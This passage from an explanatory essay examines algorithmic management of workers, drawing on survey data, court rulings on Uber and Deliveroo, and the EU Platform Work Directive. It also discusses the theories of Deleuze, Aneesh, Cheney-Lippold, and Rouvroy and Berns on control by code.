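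Shift-scheduling software is the most ordinary of the four. Shops use it to predict how busy they will be from past sales, the season and customer numbers, and to assign staff accordingly. It clearly manages, and a human manager can usually change the rota. It directs when people work but doesn't evaluate how hard they work, so it becomes a means of discipline only if those who turn down shifts start getting fewer. Yet it can give people short shifts at short notice, which Jarrahi and colleagues link to stress, unstable incomes and conflict with family life. A company can therefore control workers without monitoring them. The legal scholar Karen Levy and the researcher Solon Barocas call this "refractive" surveillance, because the shop collects data on its customers and uses it to set staff hours.

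A freelance site's search ranking orders freelancers for clients without giving anyone instructions. This is closer to displaying goods than to anything a manager used to do, so "delegation" describes it badly and "co-optation" describes it well. Whether it is also control depends on the ranking criteria. Freelancers sorted by price are simply competing, but a site that favours those who reply fastest rewards conduct it wants. Freelancers such as Fanny, who felt she had to be available around the clock, then adjust their lives to the ranking. Many online platforms also monitor workers directly. In a survey by two EU bodies, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported surveillance of their screens, according to WageIndicator.

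### How common the tools are in ordinary firms

The highest figures come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD working paper that reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey asked about 15 uses of software, from assigning shifts to tracking fatigue, and counted a firm as an adopter if it used software for at least one of them.

| | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
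|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

Outside the United States, evaluation is much less common than instruction or monitoring. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance, and 23% reported tools that reward good performance. A 2023 review by Lippert and colleagues, cited by Krzywdzinski and colleagues, likewise found that traditional workplaces generally do not use the most criticised practices, such as automated sanctions and dismissal. In American firms, by contrast, more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools.

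The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition. A firm that uses software only to record working hours counts as using algorithmic management, although few people would say that an algorithm controls its staff. Most managers who used the tools said their decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

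Workers themselves report lower numbers. The JRC's AIM-WORK survey covered more than 70,000 workers in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 24% of EU workers said digital tools allocated their working time automatically, and 12% said their employer monitored their calls or emails. The JRC found algorithmic management less common than digital monitoring, which employers widely use to track working hours and when workers enter and leave the building.

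The gap between 79% and 24% is smaller than it looks. Managers answer for a whole firm, which may use a tool in only one department, while workers answer for themselves and may not know what the software does. The OECD's 79% also covers any of 15 tools, while the 24% covers only one. Neither survey measures how often the software's decision is final, so neither can show whether a warehouse supervisor makes the decision or only signs off on it.

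## When the law counts an algorithm as control

Whether an app manages people or controls them is mostly a question of vocabulary for researchers, but in court the answer can decide whether a courier has a right to a minimum wage and paid holiday. Many countries reserve such rights for people who work under someone else's control rather than as independent businesses. Judges have therefore had to decide whether software can exercise that kind of control, and they have reached different conclusions about the same app.

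### Subordination

Lawyers in much of Europe use the term subordination for working under another's authority. France's highest court for civil and labour cases, the Cour de cassation, has long defined it as work for an employer with the power to give orders, check that the worker follows them and punish failures. These powers match Edwards's direction, evaluation and discipline almost exactly, so a French judge and a labour process theorist looking at the same app would collect much the same evidence.

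A theorist wants to explain how an employer gets effort out of people, while a judge wants to know whether a person needs the law's protection. Management scholars also count mild influence as control, such as Uber's tip to drivers about bottled water. A judge would probably ignore the tip unless disregarding it had consequences for drivers. Researchers can score control from one to seven in a survey, but a judge has to place the whole relationship in a single legal category.

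Control isn't always necessary for worker status either. In a British case about a solicitor who was a member of a law firm's partnership, the judge Baroness Hale said that not all workers are in a subordinate position. The solicitor qualified for protection because she could not sell her services to anyone else and was an integral part of the firm's business.

British law also has a category between employee and independent business, called "worker". A worker personally does work for someone who isn't a client or customer of the worker's own business. Workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid leave, but only employees can claim unfair dismissal.

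### Uber's drivers in Britain

Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, brought a test case against Uber that an employment tribunal heard in 2016. Uber argued that it only supplied technology and, through a London subsidiary, acted as the drivers' booking agent. On this account, each ride was a contract between driver and passenger, and the 20% of each fare that Uber kept was a fee for its services. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021) and held that the drivers were workers.

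In Uber's contract, drivers accepted that the company did not "direct or control" them. Lord Leggatt, who gave the only judgment, refused to start his analysis from it. Uber's lawyers had drafted the contract and drivers could not negotiate it, so relying on it would have let Uber decide for itself whether the law applied. He also held that such clauses were void, because British law does not let a company contract out of the minimum wage.

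He looked instead at how the service worked, and he gave most weight to pay in the full judgment, which The National Archives publishes. Uber set the fares and its own share of them, and when a passenger complained, it could give a refund without asking the driver. It hid the destination from drivers until pick-up. If a driver turned down too many requests, the app sent warnings and then shut the driver out for ten minutes, which an internal Uber document called a "penalty". Uber vetted the cars and suggested the routes, and drivers bore the cost of any detour the passenger had not approved. It dropped drivers whose average rating stayed too low. It also stopped drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details, so drivers could not build up regular customers. In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's standards.

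Uber stressed that drivers chose their own hours. Lord Leggatt replied that casual workers such as fruit pickers may be free to stay at home and still be workers on the days they turn up. Uber defended its rules on refusing rides by saying that refusals delayed passengers. He did not doubt that they did, but said that an employer's rules usually serve the business too, and that the question was whether these rules subordinated the drivers. Uber also argued that some of its controls only followed the licensing rules for private hire cars. He answered that control required by law is still control, and that the licensing rules might make Uber's booking-agent model unlawful.

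The judges also upheld the tribunal's definition of working time, which includes waiting for requests. Uber had wanted to count only the time with a passenger in the car.

### Two French answers about one app

French law presumes that people on certain business registers are not employees, and a driver must prove subordination to overcome this presumption. The driver in the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°374 du 4 mars 2020* (2020) started in October 2016 and lost his account the following April. The court upheld a ruling that he had been an employee all along and that his self-employed status was fictitious.

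The judges found each of the three powers in the software. Uber's algorithm set a fare based on a particular route, and the company had cut the driver's pay several times for taking an "inefficient" one, which showed that it gave directions and checked whether he followed them. After three refusals, the app asked whether he was still there and could log him out. He could also lose his account over cancelled trips or passengers' complaints, which showed that Uber had the power to punish him, whether or not the complaints were true.

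Uber argued that it had merely exercised the right of any business to end a contract with an unreliable partner, and that it used GPS tracking only to find the nearest driver. The Cour de cassation upheld the ruling anyway, citing fares, refusals and sanctions more than tracking. Tracking alone does not require a driver to do anything, though the court's emphasis may surprise scholars who worry about surveillance.

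Five years later, in July 2025, the same court applied the same definition and upheld the opposite result. By then Uber had changed the app, partly to comply with a 2019 French transport law. The ruling appears in the Université de Montpellier's *La qualification de contrat de travail*, a course pack for law students.

| | Britain, 2021 | France, 2020 | France, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information before accepting | Passenger's rating, but no destination | Destination sometimes missing; eight seconds to answer | Minimum pay, trip time and distance; fifteen seconds to answer |
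| Refusing too many rides | Warnings, then a ten-minute lockout | Temporary logout after three refusals | Logout after three refusals, but the driver could return with one click |
| Pay | Uber set the fare | Uber set the fare and cut it for "inefficient" routes | Uber set the fare, as French law allowed; one cut on record |
| Own customers | Uber banned contact after the trip | None through the app | A "favourite driver" feature, and freedom to work elsewhere |
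| Outcome | Worker | Employee | Self-employed |

Some of the differences are real. A driver who knows what a trip will pay can make a business decision about whether to take it, and being logged out is hardly a punishment when the driver can log back in with one click. The 2019 law also barred platforms from dropping drivers for refusing rides.

The 2025 reasoning still has gaps. The judges did not address the driver's point that Uber could close his account if his rating fell below 4.5. The lower court also relied on a contract clause saying that Uber did not control the driver, the kind of clause that Lord Leggatt had struck out. The Cour de cassation doesn't retry the facts, so it held only that the lower court could reach its conclusion from its findings. In *Uber n'est pas un employeur*, the law firm CMS nevertheless described the court as changing sides, since the court had previously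 left Uber exposed to employment claims.

### Substitutes and entrepreneurs

Deliveroo won *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023) in the UK Supreme Court because its riders' contract let them send almost anyone in their place, a right that few riders seem to have found useful. The case concerned riders in Camden and Kentish Town who wanted their union to bargain for them. According to *No collective bargaining rights for Deliveroo drivers* (2023), a note by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, the judges considered the right totally inconsistent with an employment relationship. Deliveroo did not police substitution or end riders' contracts for accepting too few orders.

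The judges were applying the right to join trade unions in the European Convention on Human Rights, so their question differed slightly from the one in the Uber case. Still, the ruling shows that the rest of the app may matter little once a worker can hand the job to someone else. Conor, the rider who noted that he would have to lend a substitute his phone, might have thought the right to send one less important than the judges did.

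In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber drivers were employees and described algorithmic management as a "modern relationship of authority", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status* (2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in January 2026. It held that six drivers who had joined the case on Uber's side were self-employed, as Allwork.Space's *Dutch Court Rejects Employee Status For Uber Drivers* (2026) reports, and declined to give all drivers one status. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) lists the signs of entrepreneurship that counted toward self-employment, including several sources of income, personal liability and freedom to work across platforms.

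Two Dutch drivers could therefore follow identical instructions from the same app and have different legal statuses. This makes sense if the law exists to protect people who depend on one company, because a driver with three sources of income can more easily leave any of them. It also makes the law hard to enforce, since a union can't settle every driver's status in a single case.

### Does steering make an employer?

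Critics of platforms sometimes argue that a company whose app steers workers must be their employer. Platforms reply that every marketplace has to steer the people who trade there, by removing fraudsters, handling payments and letting customers warn each other about bad service. They argue that rules and ratings do not make a company an employer, since hotel-booking sites use both without employing the hotels.

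In the Uber case, Lord Leggatt compared Uber with hotel booking sites. Like Uber, a booking site imposes standard terms, takes a fee and may handle complaints. But the hotel sets its own price and decides what kind of service to offer. Guests choose between hotels, with the help of ratings the site publishes, and can book directly next time. Uber's passengers got the nearest available driver, so ratings could not help them choose. Uber used the ratings internally to decide which drivers to warn or remove.

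This is a good answer to the objection, but it also shows that the critics' argument is incomplete. Steering people is not enough to make a company their employer, since the operator of the San Diego toll road steers thousands of drivers without employing them. The critics also need to show that the company sets the price, can punish people who don't comply, and keeps them from building their own businesses. All of these were true of Uber in the British case.

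Freelance sites are harder to classify. On Upwork, freelancers bid for projects and clients choose between them, much as guests choose between hotels. But Upwork has warned freelancers against taking clients elsewhere, taken screenshots of their work and closed the accounts of people who rarely won projects. Most freelancers on the site are probably independent under Lord Leggatt's comparison because they have power over their prices. The case for independence would be weaker for someone who gets nearly all their income from the site and has no way to keep clients after leaving it.

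When courts look for particular features, they also show companies which ones to change. A platform might give drivers more information and stop locking them out, yet keep its power over pay. A court that considered only lockouts and hidden destinations would miss Uber's dynamic pricing in Britain, which gives the company more control over pay, the factor Lord Leggatt gave most weight.

### The Platform Work Directive

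The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires the law to presume that a person is an employee where facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work. The platform can rebut this presumption only by proving that no employment relationship exists. In France, this would reverse the starting point for drivers in both Uber cases.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed five signs of control, such as setting pay limits and supervising work electronically, and any two would have triggered the presumption. The final text drops the list and refers instead to national law, collective agreements and practice, and to the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Its effect therefore depends on how much evidence national judges require before applying the presumption. If they require full proof of subordination, the presumption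 will add nothing, because that proof would already win the worker's case. If a lockout and a rating threshold are enough, platforms will have to explain them. DLA Piper's *French Supreme Court's ruling on Uber drivers* notes that the Directive may challenge the approach French judges took in 2025.

The Directive also regulates the software itself and defines two types. Automated monitoring systems monitor, supervise or evaluate work electronically. Automated decision-making systems take or support decisions that significantly affect people, such as those on recruitment, job offers, pay, working time and the closing of accounts. Because the definition includes "support", a platform can't escape the rules by having a manager approve what the software recommends. The rules cover only labour platforms, so they don't apply to a warehouse that scores its staff with similar software.

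Platforms must tell people that they use such systems and explain the main factors behind the decisions. They may not process data about a person's emotional state or private conversations, collect data when the person is neither working nor offering to work, or try to predict whether someone will join a union. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. People can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must correct a decision that infringes their rights. Most of these protections also apply to the self-employed. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, also summarises a duty not to use the systems in a way that puts undue pressure on people. That duty protects only those with employment status.

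Platforms may still use ratings, automatic dispatch and pay that changes from trip to trip. Under the Directive, the British driver who wondered whether two refusals had led to fewer offers would have had a right to know whether refusals counted, but not a right to receive offers regardless of them.

### After the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and almost all missed the deadline. The day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three that had adopted the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, put the final number at four. The fourth was probably Lithuania, because the Hungarian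 news site 444 lists it with the other three in the keywords for Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026).

No government voted against the Directive in 2024 and only Germany abstained, according to the blog post *Zero for 27* (2026), by Thoughts of a European. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, was still asking the government for a draft bill in the autumn of 2026. It also wanted food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support this in *Employees without Employers* (2026) because platforms in Germany use subcontractors. A subcontractor may then be the courier's formal employer while the platform's app assigns the work, so proving that the courier is an employee does not make the platform responsible.

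The delay matters to workers because, unlike an EU regulation, a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until it becomes part of national law. Judges should interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where they can, but they can't create a presumption that their legislature has not passed. The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

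### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions agree on labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Delegates passed Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. The treaty covers pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management and the correct classification of workers, among other subjects, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026).

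The convention applies to platform workers whatever their legal status, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). A courier whom judges consider self-employed would therefore have at least some protection under it, whereas laws that protect only employees can exclude such a courier entirely. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and national governments still have to decide whether to do so.

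## Theories of a society ordered by code

A judge deciding whether Uber controls its drivers looks at orders, checks and punishments that all come from one company. Writers on the societal sense of algorithmic control are more interested in software that steers people without giving them orders. A cash machine offers a few buttons and an online shop makes suggestions, and both change people's behaviour without telling them what to do. Aneesh, Deleuze, the American media scholar John Cheney-Lippold, and Rouvroy and Berns each tried to explain how this can amount to control.

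### Algocracy

Aneesh asked how offshore work was organised. By 2006 India's IT industry employed over a million people, some of whom processed insurance claims, kept accounts or wrote software for American companies without leaving India. American managers couldn't supervise these workers in person, and the workers were often employed by a different firm from the client, so the client couldn't manage them through its own hierarchy. In *Global Labor* (2009), Aneesh concluded that the software organised them.

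He compared this with two familiar ways of organising work. A bureaucracy organises work through legal rules, which people obey whoever holds the office, and a market organises it through price. An algocracy organises it through programming code.

The clearest example comes from the earlier article in which Aneesh introduced the idea. A bank teller fills in a form on a computer. A manager with a rulebook would tell the teller where the address goes, check the forms later and reprimand anyone who got it wrong. The software controls the work by removing the alternatives. The phone number field won't accept an address, so none of those steps is needed. An offshore claims office could run the same way. The program might show a clerk in Delhi one claim, keep it on screen until the clerk had filled in every field, and then pass the file to the next person, who could be in New Jersey.

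Aneesh drew a bold conclusion from this. Weber thought that lasting authority needs legitimacy, meaning that people accept its right to command them. Aneesh argued that code doesn't need it, because the teller has no other route to compare it with. (The philosopher John Danaher later applied the word "algocracy" to public decisions, where he considers the lack of legitimacy a threat.)

Software can leave a worker with "no alternatives" on a single screen, but rarely across a whole job. A field that requires ten digits will accept the wrong ten, and a clerk in a hurry may type anything that opens the next page. Employers therefore still need supervisors, contracts or spot checks to get honest work. Price also still matters, since low wages were a large part of India's appeal to American firms. Aneesh allowed for some of this, treating the three forms as ideal types and writing that code had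 not completely replaced bureaucratic order.

Algocracy is still a useful name for one part of control. Mjam's limit on refused orders is a bureaucratic rule, even though software applies it, because a rider can break it and take the consequences. Deliveroo hid the customer's address until the rider had collected the food. This was algocratic in Aneesh's sense, because the app gave the rider no way to see the address and so no way to disobey.

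### Deleuze and modulation

In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), a short essay that grew out of his 1986 seminar on Foucault, Deleuze argued that a new kind of society was replacing the "disciplinary" societies Foucault had described. In Foucault's account, disciplinary societies reached their height at the start of the twentieth century and moved people from one enclosed place to another: the family, then school, the barracks and the factory, and sometimes the hospital or prison. Each place had its own rules, and people started again in each. Deleuze thought that all these institutions had been in crisis since the Second World War. He called the new kind of society a society of control, taking the word "control" from the American novelist William Burroughs.

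Gilles Deleuze compared enclosures to moulds, which press everyone into a fixed shape. Control, he argued, works by modulation, like a "self-deforming cast" that changes from one moment to the next. For example, the factory kept wages steady and as low as it could, while the modern corporation keeps varying each person's salary through challenges and contests. In education, continuous assessment was replacing the examination. He wrote that people in a disciplinary society were always starting again, while in a society of control "one is never finished with anything".

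*Power and Progress in Late Capitalism*, an essay on Deleuze's postscript, offers a newer example. In April 2021, Chinese state television broadcast an undercover report on food delivery, in which an official earned the equivalent of £4.52 in a twelve-hour shift. The essay describes how delivery apps set time limits from the average speed of earlier trips, reward riders who beat the limit and dock the pay of those who miss it. Unlike Deleuze's mould, which is fixed, the limit changes with the riders' behaviour. If riders take 30 minutes on average over some route, the app allows 30. If some then speed up to earn the bonus and the average drops to 28, the app allows 28, and a rider who always takes 29 minutes goes from being early to being late.

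Modulation also changes how institutions see people. A disciplinary institution identified a person by a signature and a number in a register. In a society of control, Deleuze thought, what matters is a code that acts as a password, granting or refusing access. Individuals become "dividuals", divisible into pieces of data. A lender sees a credit score, an insurer sees a postcode and an advertiser sees a list of clicks, without needing to know the whole person. Deleuze cited his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where people open barriers with an electronic card that might stop working on a given day or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the computer that tracks where everyone is mattered more than the barrier.

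Deleuze wrote in the essay that machines express a society but do not determine it. He saw capitalism as the deeper cause, because it had moved from making things to selling services and from confining people to keeping them in debt. He would not say that control was worse than discipline. Neighbourhood clinics, for example, could free patients from the hospital but also bring controls as harsh as confinement. He advised people neither to fear nor to hope, but "only to look for new weapons".

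### Whether control replaced enclosure

*Power and Progress in Late Capitalism* points out that Deleuze never defined control and described only how a society of control operates. Burroughs supplied part of a definition. He thought that control requires leaving a person some choice, or at least the appearance of it, and that someone with total power over another person's actions is using that person rather than controlling them. By that standard, a form field that leaves a bank teller no alternative isn't control, so Aneesh and Deleuze may be describing nearly opposite things.

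Deleuze also dates the shift from discipline to control inconsistently. Seb Franklin's *Periodizing With Control* compares three of his texts from the period. In one, Deleuze writes that Foucault was among the first to say that we have already left disciplinary societies behind. In the postscript, he sees control fast approaching. In the third, leftovers of discipline persist "for years on end". The techniques that Deleuze linked to control are also older than his account suggests. Foucault used the term biopower for the management of populations through forecasts, averages and insurance, and traced it to the eighteenth century, alongside the prison and the barracks. If statistics and enclosure developed together, there was no clean break between discipline and control.

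Enclosure also persists. Antoine Morin-Racine, in *Définir la société de contrôle* (2025), notes that while asylums emptied from the 1970s onwards, prisons filled up. Warehouse workers spend the day inside one building while scanners time them. Even the electronic ankle tag, a common example of control, confines its wearer to the house.

Gilbert and Goffey don't consider the sketchiness of Deleuze's essay a fault, because he thought carefully about different kinds of writing and first published this piece in a fairly popular magazine. That excuses the essay's length better than its failure to define "control", since a short article for a wide audience can still explain its main term. The text itself gives a better defence, because Deleuze evidently didn't think that control covered everyone. He expected that older methods might return in modified form, and he wrote that three-quarters of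 humanity were too poor for debt and too numerous to confine.

Franklin goes further and values Deleuze's essay mainly as a method for studying power, technology and the economy together. This reading answers the charge of bad history but gives up Deleuze's most striking claim, that one kind of society was replacing another. Morin-Racine takes a middle position in which discipline and control overlap and sometimes complement each other. *Power and Progress in Late Capitalism* does too, but still calls control the primary mechanism of power today. That is the most reasonable version of the claim, but supporting it requires some way of measuring which mechanism is primary. The paper instead offers what it calls "impressionistic vignettes" about couriers and overworked bankers, among others.

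James Brusseau, in *Deleuze's Postscript on the Societies of Control Updated for Big Data*, restated the theory thirty years later. He thinks marketers now exercise control in three steps. They track people through phones, cards and number-plate cameras, predict what each person will do next, and target them with an incentive. A shopper might receive a coupon before she has decided to go shopping. Nobody forbids her anything, and she may enjoy it. Brusseau considers Deleuze's gloomy tone out of date because he sees no central power to plot against, only companies competing for customers.

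He also thinks such incentives are nearly impossible to resist, which seems wrong, since people ignore coupons all the time. His point about missed opportunities is stronger. If LinkedIn shows a user's profile to recruiters in some cities but not others, she won't be angry about the job she didn't get because, unlike someone who is openly turned away, she never knew it existed.

### An invented browsing record

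Brusseau's marketers must group people before they can target them. In *A New Algorithmic Identity*, Cheney-Lippold (2011) studied how marketing and web analytics companies do this by inferring identity categories, such as gender, from the pages people visit. The software infers both who belongs in a category and what the category consists of.

A hypothetical company wants to know which visitors to its clients' websites are men. It first surveys 1,000 men and 1,000 women and records which pages they visit. A technology news page attracts 30% of the men and 10% of the women, so a man is three times as likely as a woman to visit it. A football results page attracts 24% of the men and 12% of the women, a ratio of two to one. A shop selling knitting patterns attracts 2% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of one to four.

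Ana did not take part in the survey, so the software starts with even odds that she is male. Each time she visits a page, it multiplies those odds by the page's ratio, treating every visit as separate evidence. It labels her male once the probability passes 80%.

| Ana's visits so far | Odds, male to female | Probability of "male" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | None |
| Technology news | 3 to 1 | 75% | None |
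| Football results | 6 to 1 | 86% | Male |
| Knitting patterns | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | None |

A system that infers gender from browsing might label Ana a man while she reads about football and drop the label when she moves on to knitting. While she has that label, she might see advertisements for razors. Nobody has asked her about her gender, and she doesn't know that the system added or removed the label.

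So far only Ana's label has changed, but the meaning of "male" also changes when the company updates its ratios using its own labels instead of a new survey. Suppose 2,000 new visitors arrive, half of them men, with the same habits as before, so that 300 men and 100 women read the technology page. The software labels everybody correctly except 40 of those 100 women, whom it labels as men because they also follow football. It now counts 1,040 "men", of whom 340 read the technology page, and 960 "women", of whom 60 do. The shares are 32.7% and 6.25%, so the ratio has risen from 3 to about 5.2. The next visitor who reads only that page goes from 50% to 84% likely to be male, and the software labels them "male" after one click.

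Something similar has happened in practice. A woman whom Google had classed as a man explained in Nautilus that a model which associates technology sites with men will mislabel women who visit them, and that each mistake makes those sites look even more male-dominated.

Cheney-Lippold called this kind of power "soft biopolitics". Biopolitics is Foucault's word for governing a population through facts about its life, such as birth rates and health. In the soft version, the categories shift as new data arrive, and companies act on people by changing what they see online rather than giving them orders. The word "modulation" in his subtitle comes from Deleuze, and Ana's record is an example of what it could mean in practice.

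But the ordinary meaning of "man" limits how far the software's category can drift. Razor companies pay for the label because they want to reach people who shave their faces. If too many of those labelled "male" were women like Ana, the advertisements would sell fewer razors and the companies would complain. The philosopher Robin James, writing for The Society Pages, also doubts that the new identities replace the old ones, and describes the technology as an upgrade that makes existing racial and gender hierarchies more efficient.

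"Soft" also poorly describes some uses of inferred categories. Gandy (2018), reviewing Cheney-Lippold's later book *We Are Data*, notes that its first chapter opens with drones targeting people an algorithm has classed as terrorists. How soft the control is depends on what people do with the label. A wrong advertisement does Ana no harm, but a lender or employer who relied on a wrong label could harm her seriously.

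### Governing through statistical doubles

Cheney-Lippold wrote about marketing, and Rouvroy and Berns (2013) thought the same logic was spreading to security, health and administration. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, they took their main term from Foucault, who used "governmentality" for the ideas and techniques with which authorities steer people's conduct. Algorithmic governmentality has three stages, which blur together in practice.

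In the first stage, governments and companies collect data by default, often before they know what they will use it for. People leave traces that seem too trivial to guard, such as a purchase, a journey or a typed word. In the second stage, software searches these traces for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. In the third, someone uses the correlations to predict what people will do and changes their surroundings to make some actions more likely and others less.

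Rouvroy and Berns illustrate the last stage with a flight from Brussels to Pisa. A traveller finds a ticket for €180, looks elsewhere for a cheaper one, and returns within half an hour to find the price has risen to €230. The airline's site has profiled her as a "captive traveller" who needs this flight, and the sudden rise frightens her into buying. If she knows to change computers and internet address, she can still get the €180 price. Rouvroy and Berns do not name the airline or report any measurements, so the example illustrates their argument but is not evidence for it.

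They argue that such a system governs without norms. A law is public and exists before anyone acts, and a person can break it and accept the penalty. Older statistics gave people an average they could compare themselves with and reject. A profile is unpublished and changes with the behaviour it describes, so nobody can be sure whether they are obeying it.

The system also governs without addressing people as subjects capable of understanding and deciding. It works on what Rouvroy and Berns call our "statistical doubles", combinations of correlations. The data are fragments too small to mean much to the person who left them, and the profiles built from them cover many people at once. No one asks the traveller what she wants at any stage. In a 2014 talk, published in *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), Rouvroy described this as the difference between reflex and reflection.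 The system sends an alert, and the traveller reacts before she has thought about it.

One objection is that people choose the data, the purpose and the threshold. Rouvroy and Berns expected this and said they do not think the systems arise without human intentions. Rouvroy added that even "raw" data take a great deal of work, because data scientists clean and rank them. "Without norms" must therefore mean, more narrowly, that the system compares each person with shifting correlations instead of with a published rule or an average. That seems right, but the 80% line in Ana's case is still a norm, although unlike a law it is secret and easy to change.

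They also claim that false positives will never count as failures in a system meant to catch fraud or terrorism, because its aim is to miss no real cases. Take an airport where 100 of 100,000 passengers are smuggling. A program that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will flag 1,998 innocent people, about 96% of all those it flags. An agency might well call this a success. "Never" is too strong, though, because searches use up money and staff time, and the wrongly accused can vote. The Dutch childcare benefits affair became a national scandal because people came to see the false accusations as failures.

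Rouvroy and Berns reject the idea that profiling dissolves the individual, and note that many people on social networks are obsessed with presenting themselves. They also accept that software that makes trivial choices for us might free our minds for better things. They worry that people have no relationship with their statistical doubles and so find it hard to challenge them. Rouvroy lists things that data misses entirely, including plans that nobody carried out, the unpredictable part of the future, and misery and pity, which is why she would rather face a human judge than a robot.

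More recent work has tried to make the theory concrete. Pop Stefanija and Pierson (2023), in *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, ask what would give people more room to act within such systems. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche (2024), in *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, start from digital border controls and ask what happens to collective life when software sorts people into groups. Rouvroy had earlier illustrated the problem with an online bookshop that recommends titles bought by people with similar tastes. Its customers belong to a community whose members can never meet, so they would find it hard to organise a protest.

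### Testing claims of this size

According to Franklin, the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun argued in 2006 that talk of control risks sustaining what it criticises. A theorist who describes computers that follow everyone everywhere is repeating what the companies selling those computers would like their customers to believe. Deliveroo's riders hurried because they believed in a system of punishment that, at the time, often did nothing, so a critic who told them that the app tracked everything they did would have helped the company.

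Franklin accepts that Chun's worry fits much of the writing that uses Deleuze's concept, but thinks that Deleuze's own texts, read closely, undermine the idea that control is wholly new. Rouvroy replies more simply, by separating what data scientists actually do from "Big Data ideology", the belief that numbers give direct access to reality, and says that she is criticising the ideology too. This reply works as long as a writer keeps the two apart. The claim that profiling makes disobedience seem impossible is about how the systems look, and is not a finding about how well they work.

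Whether they work is hard to establish. Luke Munn's *Approaching Algorithmic Power* (2019) describes two obstacles to studying algorithms. Researchers who study an algorithm as code run into company secrets, and those who study it as a whole find it too complex to grasp. The four theories mostly take the second approach.

The theories of Deleuze, Aneesh and Cheney-Lippold are easier to check when broken into narrower claims. If Deleuze was right that tracking replaces confinement, countries that track more people should lock up fewer of them, and the growth of prisons counts against him. Defenders can answer that control and discipline overlap, but then they need to say what evidence would count against the revised theory. Aneesh's account implies that firms with tightly scripted software should need fewer supervisors. Researchers could test Cheney-Lippold's account by browsing under invented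 identities and recording how the labels assigned to them change.

Rouvroy and Berns's theory implies that people will rarely contest their profiles. The Uber drivers who obtained their own data are evidence against this, but they knew which company to ask and had lost money. Someone who never saw a job advertisement has no similar sign that a profile affected them. The theory is therefore more plausible for advertising and search than for platform work, where the effects appear in people's pay.

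### Control without a controller

All four theories describe control that seems to have no controller, but in different senses. In the offices Aneesh describes, nobody gives orders while the work is going on, because a programmer already built them into the form. The programmer is absent in much the same ordinary way as whoever wrote a rulebook.

Deleuze meant that power has no centre. He called the corporation "a spirit, a gas" and wrote that it now had only stockholders. Brusseau's competing marketers are a clearer example of this. Each steers shoppers on purpose, but nobody plans the combined effect of their coupons.

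In Rouvroy and Berns's account, no person judges the individual. Software infers from correlations that the traveller to Pisa is desperate, and perhaps no one ever wrote down how desperate travellers behave. The software still serves the airline's aim of selling its ticket for more.

The cybernetic idea of control helps to show that control without a controller is coherent only in the sense that no one makes the individual decisions. A thermostat works in an empty house, so control does not need a controller who is present or who makes each decision. It does need a target, which someone usually sets. The delivery app is a harder case because its target changes automatically, and nobody at the company may ever have chosen 28 minutes. But somebody chose the rule that turned 30 into 28, and the company gains from that rule and could change it at any time.

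The version with no centre is weaker. If thousands of marketers pull shoppers in different directions and no one sets a target for the overall result, they influence shoppers and may produce a pattern, but no one is steering shoppers towards a goal. Sociologists can still call this control in the broad sense that covers gossip and schooling, as long as they don't also treat the system as having a purpose. Deleuze came close to doing both when he urged the young to discover what they were "being made to serve", but capitalists may benefit from a pattern of behaviour without having arranged it.

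The phrase can also excuse people too easily. Newsreel Asia's *Algorithms Now Decide Wages, Work, Punishment in India's App Economy* reports a study of app workers in India, which found that Amazon managers refused to help workers who had lost shifts or received warnings. The managers said that the algorithm had made the decision and that they could not override it. Some of these workers had been falsely accused or affected by a software glitch. The managers may well have been unable to override the algorithm, in which case it controlled them too, but Amazon could have given them a way to do so.

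## Automated decisions by states and platforms

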